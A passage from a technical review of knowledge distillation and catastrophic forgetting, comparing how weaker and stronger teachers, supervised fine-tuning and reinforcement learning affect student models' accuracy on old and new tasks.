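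$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} = a\,P - b\,N - c\,R + d\,W$$

where $c$ is the fraction of $R$ that the student loses, just as $b$ is the fraction it loses of the negative flips $N$, and $d$ is the fraction of $W$ that it newly gets right. Overwriting should make $b$ much larger than $c$. Interference that has nothing to do with the teacher's errors should make them about equal.

The comparison should use these fractions, not the raw counts, because ViT-T is right on 90% of the images that ViT-S gets right. Both models are right on 70.9% of the validation images, and only ViT-S is right on another 7.9%. Suppose that ViT-S, after copying ViT-T, loses correct answers on 3% of all images. If 2.8 of those 3 points come from images that ViT-T gets wrong, then $b$ is 35% and $c$ is about 0.3%, and overwriting explains nearly all of the loss. If the losses fall evenly, $b$ and $c$ are both 3.8%, but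 90% of the lost answers are still ones that ViT-T had right.

Even these fractions would leave some cases in doubt. The teacher might be right about one photograph of a green lemon but wrong about most of those in the training data. If the student then starts to misclassify that photograph, the loss counts towards $c$ even though wrong targets caused it. The teacher might also be wrong about a photograph on which the student makes a different mistake. That loss counts towards $b$, although the student did not copy the teacher's answer. With 1,000 classes, two models rarely make the same mistake by chance, so checking whether the student's new answer matches the teacher's would settle many of these cases. Some $c$ losses might also come from retraining itself, and retraining the student on true labels alone would show how many.

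*MuDD* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale breakdown of this kind. Each of 130 volunteers secretly picked a number from 1 to 10, then denied having picked each number when a recorded voice asked about it. The teacher network used the electrical response of the volunteer's skin, a fairly reliable sign of deception. The students had to identify the number from video alone or audio alone.

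Distillation corrected 20 of the audio student's errors and introduced 13 new ones. The teacher was also wrong in 8 of those 13 cases, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to the teacher's errors. The teacher was right in the other 5, so its answers on those cases cannot have caused the new errors.

We can't tell from these numbers which effect was larger. The audio student was right in about 39 cases before distillation, but we can't work out $b$ and $c$ without knowing how many of those the teacher got wrong. If the teacher was wrong in about 24 of them, we would expect 8 of the 13 losses to fall there even if the losses were spread evenly across the 39 cases. The experiment also differs from naive distillation because the true labels stayed in the loss, and Jiang and colleagues seem to have trained a new student for distillation instead of continuing from the earlier one.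 Some of the changed answers may therefore be ordinary variation between two training runs.

The same count on the ImageNet students would be much more informative, because 50,000 validation images would give precise values for both fractions. If the distilled models still exist, it would need only the predictions of each teacher and of each student before and after distillation.

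## Forgetting in language models and how much of it can be recovered

Roth and colleagues tested their ImageNet students on the same kinds of photographs the students had trained on, with the same 1,000 classes. But developers of language models usually want a model that trains on another model's chat answers to still be able to solve equations and write code, even if those answers contained neither.

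### Learning from another model's text

A language model can copy a teacher without seeing the teacher's probabilities. The teacher writes answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains to predict each answer one token at a time:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. This is supervised fine-tuning, where the target at each position is a single token instead of a full set of probabilities. But averaged over everything the teacher might write, this loss is equivalent to the forward KL divergence, so the student that minimizes it is still a perfect copy of the teacher.

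During training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this mismatch as the drawback of training on a teacher's text. If the student phrases a step of a proof in a way the teacher never would, it has not been trained to continue from there.

If the training data are all chat, they contain no teacher answers to algebra problems, so the student is never directly trained to replace its own algebra answers with the teacher's. Most of the losses on algebra tests are therefore interference, a side effect of training on other tasks, rather than overwriting. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because the student could learn to skip steps from the teacher's chat answers and then do the same in algebra.

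Small losses in accuracy also build up over a long answer. On problems that take 20 steps, all of which must be right, a drop in per-step accuracy from 99% to 97% lowers the share of problems solved from 82% to 54%. On single-step problems, the same drop lowers that share by two percentage points.

### Forgetting and the distance from the original model

The main alternative to supervised fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Text written by the model being trained is called on-policy data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. It measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming.

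For supervised fine-tuning, Shenfeld and colleagues took mathematics solutions from DeepSeek R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, both much stronger than the student, and kept only responses that reached the correct answer. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at equal accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened them as it improved the new task. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older abilities. On the chemistry task, students with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the one with 3 billion. A student can therefore lose abilities by copying correct answers from a stronger teacher.

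To find out what determines how much a network forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues built an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a network on two tasks together, classifying pictures of clothing and telling even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even number counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd number for an odd one, so many different sets of answers could be fully correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone. In one version of supervised fine-tuning, every even digit was labeled 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, each even digit was labeled either 0 or 4, and each odd digit either 1 or 5.

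Forgetting of the clothing task depended almost entirely on how far the network's answers on the digits had moved from its original ones. With $s$ for the original model's probabilities, $p$ for the trained model's and $n$ inputs $x$ from the new task, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(s(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

A curve fitted to this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained at most 55%. In the language models, the distance explained 71%. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks. Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting penalises essentially the same quantity.

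Two further results suggest that forgetting depends more on the distance from the network's original answers than on the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the network the correct labels closest to its original answers, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A network trained on the outputs of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning also matched that teacher on both the new task and the old one, so copying a teacher does little harm if the teacher's answers are close to the student's own.

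A small calculation shows why on-policy data keeps a model close to its starting point. Suppose the original model answers a question in one correct way half the time, in another correct way 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If it samples its own answers and trains on the correct ones, it ends up choosing the two correct ways 83% and 17% of the time. The KL divergence from the original, this time with the trained model first, is 0.51, which Shenfeld and colleagues prove is the lowest possible for a perfectly accurate model. If the model instead copies a teacher that always answers in the rarer correct way, it becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is 2.30.

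Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger distance on the new task does more damage to performance on old ones. In the small experiment, training steps that increased the distance more also tended to align more closely with the direction that raises the loss on the clothing pictures. This is the gradient interference described earlier.

### Fresh text from the student itself

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B generated the texts for supervised fine-tuning, which were again filtered for correct answers. The table shows results for the two larger students. A gain is the rise in accuracy on the task the student trained on, and a drop is the average fall on the other tasks, which included competition mathematics and two safety tests. All figures are in percentage points,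 and a negative drop is an improvement.

| Student | Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
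| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These drops are far larger than the point or so that the ImageNet students lost, even though every text led to a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which probability has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, which moves probability away from the old peak to cover the new task. Reinforcement learning behaves like reverse KL, which can move the new peak into place without disturbing the old one. This explanation depends on the model starting with two peaks. With only one, forward KL causes slightly less forgetting than reverse KL. Reverse KL also starts to cause forgetting when the new task is far enough from the old knowledge.

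Training the student on correct answers it had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers. When the student instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy on the new task was about the same as with the larger model's text, or better.

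Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in which the model reads an expert's example in its prompt and then acts as its own teacher.

Distance from the original model predicted forgetting less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. They pooled very different tasks, which may partly explain the weaker correlation. Distances for the arithmetic puzzles were about 17 to 300 times those for general knowledge. Reinforcement learning always produced the smallest distance and the least forgetting, but of the two kinds of supervised text, the one that produced the larger distance sometimes caused less forgetting.

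Neither group used a weaker teacher, so what would happen with one is an inference. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would be as far from the original model as the teacher is, and one could measure that distance before training. A weaker teacher often gives little probability to answers that a good student is confident about, and if it comes from another model family, it probably phrases things differently too. Its text is then likely to be far from the student's own, so the student could forget unrelated abilities as well as learn the teacher's mistakes. Removing the wrong answers would not prevent the forgetting, because both groups had already removed them and still saw it.

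A teacher's weakness is still separate from how much its text differs from the student's own. An older model from the student's family may write text to which the student assigns fairly high probability, so training on that text may damage unrelated abilities less than training on text from a stronger model by another developer.

### Counting lost answers one by one

An average score can hide forgetting, as the transfer delta did for the ImageNet students. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models before and after training on each question separately. They also corrected for guessing, because a lucky guess that later turns into a wrong answer looks like forgetting. For questions with $k$ options, the share of apparent losses that guessing alone would produce is

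$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\text{acc}_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\text{acc}_{\text{after}}\big)$$

The fraction estimates how many questions the model got right by luck before training, and the other factor is the share of questions it got wrong afterwards. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training and 790 after, having lost 90 correct answers and gained 80. Its accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Guessing accounts for about 14 of the losses and 14 of the gains, so the model forgot about 76 answers.

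Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, most of them publicly released, on about 100 sets of questions. Forgetting was mostly low (below 10%) or moderate (10% to 20%), and larger models usually forgot less. Models that had learned to reason step by step, including some distilled from DeepSeek R1, gained a lot in mathematics and logic but forgot many answers about culture, and a benchmark average would have combined these gains and losses.

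These results are milder than those of Shenfeld and of Chen. Harmon and colleagues also saw similar forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The released models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method. Their developers also often trained them on a broad mixture of data, which seemed to reduce forgetting. Models trained narrowly on programming problems forgot a lot.

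Harmon and colleagues found that averaging a trained model's weights with the original's did not reliably help. Weight interpolation did help the ImageNet students, but their slow copy stayed near the original throughout training. The two finished models that Harmon and colleagues averaged had probably moved further apart.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the expected format. Several of the programming models wrote the number they had calculated when the question asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside code. Harmon and colleagues caution that their measure counts such cases as forgetting even if the model still has the knowledge.

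### Training on another model's chat answers

In 2026, researchers ran experiments much closer to naive distillation from a weaker model. They trained several students on other models' answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a test of following instructions. Some did much worse on multi-step mathematics, with larger losses on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training data made no difference, so the students had not simply learned wrong solutions.

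The teachers' weakness explained only part of the loss. Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than their students. A line fitted to the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally accurate, and no loss only when the teacher was about 13 points better. The fit depends heavily on the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and tended to harm the students they taught. Without them, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the loss fell to 0.389. With 200 problems per test, a score near 50% is also uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

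The researchers considered whether the students got worse because the teacher's text was hard for them to predict, but this difficulty was only weakly related to the damage. The teacher's lists of three-digit numbers were even harder to predict than its chat answers, yet did much less damage. This does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. Text can be hard to predict because the teacher's choices are close to random, and a student that already treats those choices as random has little to change.

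The researchers tentatively suggest that the students adopted an unfamiliar way of reasoning and were bad at using it. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The best evidence for this explanation is that brief training on chat answers the students had written before the distillation usually restored most of the lost performance. Those answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks, so they could hardly have taught the mathematics again.

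Other tests support this. Starting a damaged Qwen model's solution with a few words written by the model before it was damaged raised its score quickly, but the same words helped the Llama models much less. In another run, half the training examples carried a tag for the student's own style and half carried a tag for the teacher's. After training, the student did worse only when the prompt contained the teacher's tag. If training had damaged the weights in general, the student should have done worse with either tag.

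The word "style" needs a fairly narrow meaning here. Students trained on their own answers rewritten as pirate talk lost almost nothing on mathematics, although they had presumably never solved equations in that voice. The style that matters is probably how a model breaks a problem into steps and checks them, and rewriting its answers as pirate talk can leave that unchanged.

Recovery was not always complete. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the Qwen students recovered fully on their own earlier answers, but Llama 3.3 70B did not. Letting a damaged Qwen model try each olympiad problem up to 64 times narrowed its gap with the undamaged model but did not close it. Reinforcement learning restored some students but not others.

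### Hidden and erased knowledge

Work on factual recall also distinguishes knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it has stopped using. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

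To test whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies from various points in training, briefly retrained them on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. This retraining could teach the model to answer such questions again, but not the facts needed for the second half. Accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final model. Almost all the apparent forgetting was therefore what they call spurious, meaning that the model kept the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task. Without any old data, the best prevention they found was freezing the model's lowest layers, which raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

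Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how knowledge can become hidden and show that some of it does eventually disappear. They followed the internal representation $h_a$ of each old fact $a$ while a model learned new facts, and split its movement into two parts:

$$h_a(t) - h_a(0) = \Delta\bar h(t) + \varepsilon_a(t)$$

The average shift $\Delta\bar h$ is the same for all old facts of one type, such as people's home towns, while the remainder $\varepsilon_a$ is specific to each fact. If all the new answers come from one group of cities, learning them pushes every representation towards that group. The representations of the old facts still differ from one another, but the model answers questions about all of them with cities from the new group.

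In a small transformer, recall of the old facts collapsed early in training, then partly recovered without the model seeing those facts again. Palit and colleagues trace the recovery to normalisation, which keeps each representation at a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the representation that is specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so training reverses it. But the fact-specific changes keep growing and slowly erode the old knowledge. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change in the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

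The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Accuracy on the old facts recovered on its own when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with random employers. It did not recover when the new facts followed a pattern, such as products whose type hints at the manufacturer, because the common shift remained useful. Even then, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. This test covers only one small model, but it supports the view that when accuracy falls permanently, most of the missing knowledge can be hidden rather than erased.

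A teacher's way of writing affects all the student's answers at once, much like a common shift, which may be why a few of the student's own chat answers were enough to reverse the effect. Wrong answers to particular questions are more like the fact-specific changes. In both studies of factual recall, the new facts were about different people or products and contradicted nothing the model knew, whereas a weaker teacher does contradict its student. If the student has learned to say that a green lemon is a lime, going back to its old way of writing will probably not change that answer.

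## When a weaker teacher helps and when a stronger one harms

Several groups have found that a student does better with a weaker teacher than with none, and a few have found that a stronger teacher harms the student. The weak teachers in these studies mostly taught students that had not yet learned the task. These students had few correct answers to lose, so the natural comparison is with the same student trained without a teacher.

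### Students trained from scratch

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) gave each student a teacher of the same design. The students clearly outperformed their teachers at image classification and language modelling. According to *FS-BAN* (2022), which builds on the method, the image students trained on both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. Yuan and colleagues (2019) had small networks teach larger ones, which they called reversed distillation. Their students included the untrained ResNet18 that gained 1.4 points from a weaker MobileNetV2.

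These students may not have gained much from what their teachers had learned. Yuan and colleagues compare the effect to label smoothing, which makes a student less overconfident without giving it any information about the input. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging the predictions of successive born-again networks worked less well than averaging those of independently trained networks.

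Lu and Liu tested weak teachers on a much larger scale, in language models. They trained 24 teachers, covering four sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of training text (10 to 300 billion tokens). They then distilled each teacher into an untrained student with 1.7 billion parameters, using 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. They tried six mixing weights from 0.2 to 1 for every teacher and compared the results with a student trained on the same text in the same order without a teacher.

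One teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training, was smaller than the student and had trained for less time. With a mixing weight of 0.2, it raised the student's accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks by 1.3% in relative terms, but it also worsened the student's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on new text from the training source by a relative 1.2%. The accuracy gain is only about half a percentage point on a baseline of 40.1% and could easily be chance, since two 3.8-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed were 0.7 points apart on the same benchmarks.

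The other small teachers are better evidence that a weaker teacher can help. On text from 11 other sources, the four 0.7-billion-parameter teachers trained on at least 50 billion tokens improved the student's perplexity by 1.6% to 4.4%, although all four predicted that text worse than the student would have on its own. The weakest teacher, trained on only 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on all three measures even at the best of the six weights.

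A weak teacher can help here because the text shows only one next word for each context, when several would have been reasonable. Even a poor model gives some probability to the others. If the true odds of two words are 60 to 40, a teacher's estimate of 50 to 50 is closer to the truth than a single example that shows only the first word. With enough text, the student would learn the odds on its own, and the teacher's error would then only make the student's estimates worse. That may be why perplexity on the training source was the hardest of the three measures to improve.

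Removing the text from the loss changed the result completely. The table gives perplexities on the training source, where the student trained without a teacher scored 12.2. The last column is calculated from the percentage changes Lu and Liu report for pure matching (a mixing weight of 1).

| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Student, mixing weight 0.2 | Student, pure matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B parameters, 10B tokens | 21.2 | 12.5 | 20.5 |
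| 0.7B parameters, 30B tokens | 16.3 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7B parameters, 50B tokens | 14.9 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| 1.7B parameters, 10B tokens | 16.8 | 12.3 | 16.6 |

Under pure matching, the students ended up almost exactly as good as their teachers, as expected, since the matching loss is lowest when the student's outputs equal the teacher's. The teacher that had raised benchmark accuracy by 1.3% now lowered it by 4.5% and worsened perplexity by 31.6%. The ImageNet students of Roth and colleagues stayed much further from their teachers, presumably because they already gave good answers at the start and trained for only 20 passes over familiar images. Lu and Liu's students learned only from the teacher's outputs, over 50 billion tokens.

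Lu and Liu also examined where the gains came from by checking whether the correct next token was among the ten most probable for the teacher and for the student trained alone. For 2% to 5% of tokens, it was in only the teacher's top ten, and the distilled student's perplexity on those tokens improved by 30% to 40%. For another 2% to 4%, it was in only the top ten of the student trained alone, and the distilled student's perplexity was 55% to 65% worse. These gains and losses roughly cancel out. I estimate that the largest contribution to the overall gain came from the 23% of tokens that neither model had in its top ten, where perplexity improved by about 10%.

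Lu and Liu take these figures to show how distillation works, but some of the shifts would probably appear without any teacher. Almost any second model will do better on the tokens that a first model got wrong and worse on those it got right. A second student trained on text alone would show how large this effect is. Their case against label smoothing as the explanation is stronger. Smoothing should help most on easy tokens, where models are overconfident, but distillation helped most on hard ones. The smallest teacher produced a weaker version of the same pattern.

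### Switching the teacher off

In Lu and Liu's runs, a high mixing weight made the training loss fall faster at first with every teacher, including those that left the student worse off in the end. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (Li, Chai and Heide, 2026) turns this early speedup into a method. A weaker teacher guides an untrained student early in training, while the true labels stay in the loss throughout. Once the student has matched or beaten the teacher's accuracy in two consecutive checks, the method permanently sets the teacher's part of the loss to zero.

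With a ResNet-18 as its teacher, a ResNet-50 reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet in epoch 4 instead of epoch 19. This 4.75-fold speedup is the most favourable case, and with another optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates) the speedup was only 1.62-fold. The 65% target is also low, since the teacher itself scores 70.73%. The teacher did not raise the student's best accuracy, which was 77.11% with or without it. Across 11 combinations of student, teacher, dataset and optimiser, the student's best accuracy changed by between −0.57 and +0.61 points.

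A small MobileNetV3 was too weak a teacher and slowed the ResNet-50 student down, so that it needed 37 epochs to reach 65%. The student's outputs did move closer to the teacher's, so the delay was not caused by a failure to imitate. Li and colleagues found that this teacher spread its probability more widely over the classes than the ResNet-18 did, and they conclude that its targets were easy to match but carried too little information.

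### Beating the teacher while getting worse

A strong student can beat its weak teacher and still lose accuracy by learning from it. When ConvNeXt copied ResMLP-36, it lost 1.10 points but finished 77% of the way from its teacher's accuracy to its own starting accuracy, which would count as a very good result in a weak-to-strong experiment. So although the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments mostly beat their weak supervisors, this doesn't show that a weak teacher does a strong model no harm.

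The two measures are easy to convert into each other. If the teacher's accuracy is $t$, the ceiling is $c$ and the student starts at $s_0$, then

$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} = \text{PGR}\,(c - t) - (s_0 - t)$$

The student therefore improves only if its performance gap recovered (PGR) is above $(s_0 - t)/(c - t)$. In a hypothetical task with two possible answers, if the teacher scores $t = 60\%$, the ceiling is $c = 90\%$ and the student finishes at 75%, the PGR is 0.5 regardless of the student's starting accuracy $s_0$.

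| Student's accuracy before distillation | PGR needed to break even | Transfer delta |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | −0.33 | +25 |
| 70% | 0.33 | +5 |
| 80% | 0.67 | −5 |
| 90% (already at the ceiling) | 1 | −15 |

A weaker teacher usually helps a pretrained language model that has never trained on the task. The model may have learned a lot about chess and still do badly on chess puzzles, because it hasn't learned to respond with the single best move. A weak supervisor's labels can teach it to do that even if many of them are wrong, and it can then draw on its pretraining to choose the move. A finished classifier has already learned the task from true labels, so a weaker teacher can change only which answers it gives, and most of those changes would make it less accurate.

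The starting accuracy of a pretrained model is also hard to determine because it depends on the prompt. The same model might guess at random when given only a puzzle but do quite well when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Whether weak supervision improved the model can depend on which score one uses as the baseline.

### Drops under a stronger teacher

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that training a teacher with label smoothing could make the teacher more accurate but its students worse. Smoothing pushes the probabilities of all the wrong classes towards the same value, so the teacher's outputs no longer show that a car looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

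Lu and Liu saw something similar when they trained their largest teacher for longer. The 8-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3% after 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% after 300 billion. Under pure matching, however, some stronger teachers harmed their students. One 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 30 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 11.2 on the training source. Its student finished at about 12.4, worse than the 12.2 it reached when trained alone. Because students imitate imperfectly, a strong student is partly protected from a weak teacher's errors, but a weaker student also falls short of a strong teacher. This student's loss didn't include the true text, which could have made up the difference.

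Two of the ImageNet pairs also lost accuracy under a stronger teacher. SeNet154 lost 0.07 points with VOLO-D2, but that is only about 35 validation images, too few to mean much. PiT-XS's loss of 0.71 points with CoaT-lite-mini is harder to dismiss. A teacher that is only slightly more accurate than the student still has many negative flips, and interference can lower the student's accuracy further. With data partitioning, PiT-XS gained 0.23 points from the same teacher.

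The largest reported drops come from mathematics. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Their student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher in the main runs was a presumably stronger model with 4 billion. The student already solved 89.6% of a sample of the training problems, so they trained it only on problems where it had room to improve. They describe these as problems the student fails, but the cut-off was a 75% success rate, so the student could already solve some of them most of the time.

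The student got worse in all eight configurations that Yang and colleagues count, while the matching loss kept falling. When they retrained all of the student's weights, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, fell by 10 points with either direction of the KL divergence.

They suggest that the student learned to continue its own mistakes. Suppose it writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and then has to add 6. Given this working, the teacher will probably predict 60 next, and the loss rewards the student for predicting the same. The loss does correct the student at the token where it first goes wrong, because the work up to that point is correct. But a solution could run to 16,000 tokens, and at every later position the teacher is continuing from an error.

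Two of the eight configurations don't fit this explanation well. In one, the student imitated correct reference solutions and still lost 11.7 points. The other used reinforcement learning with no teacher. Neither trained the student to match a teacher continuing from a mistake, so narrow training on hard problems may itself damage a capable student. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that training on correct solutions from a stronger model could weaken a student's other abilities.

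The measurements are also very noisy. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Three runs of one configuration, differing only in random seed, changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, and the original student scored between 40.0% and 46.7% on repeated tests. On the 2025 competition, two of the retrained students each solved one more problem than the original. Yang and colleagues rely instead on the direction of the results, since eight losses out of eight would occur by chance with probability 0.0078. Leaving out the two configurations just described raises that to about 0.03. Both figures assume that the configurations are independent, which is doubtful because most share the same 30 test problems.

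The same training code helped another student, which had a stronger teacher. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from one with 1.5 billion on grade-school problems, and its accuracy on 1,319 test questions rose from 43.6% to 48.2%. A bug therefore probably didn't cause the earlier losses. The student solved 196 questions it had previously missed, but it stopped solving 135, nearly a quarter of those it had solved before.

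### What decides the outcome

The student's starting point matters most, because the more a student knows without its teacher, the less the teacher can add. This holds even for students trained from scratch. When Lu and Liu gave the same 0.7-billion-parameter teacher to students of four sizes, the smallest student's perplexity on the training source improved by 0.1%, while the largest student's worsened by 3.2%. A student that has already been trained is the extreme case, since it has learned most of what a weaker teacher gets right.

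A low mixing weight limits the damage from a weak teacher. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the best weight for perplexity on the training source rose from 0.2 with the weakest teachers to 0.8 with the strongest. Roth and colleagues found the same tendency in trained classifiers, though a low weight wasn't enough to protect them.

How long to distill depends on how far the student is already ahead of the teacher. Li and colleagues' rule stops distillation once the student outperforms the teacher. A student that is stronger from the start would meet that condition at the first two checks, so distillation would end almost immediately.

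Which inputs a teacher teaches on can matter more than its overall accuracy. Data partitioning made the same weak teachers useful by limiting which images they taught. Yang and colleagues selected problems only by the student's weakness, leaving out those it could reliably solve. Their successful run changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems at once, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Training the original student with the same teacher on a random sample of all 8,000 candidate problems would show whether the selection caused the drop.
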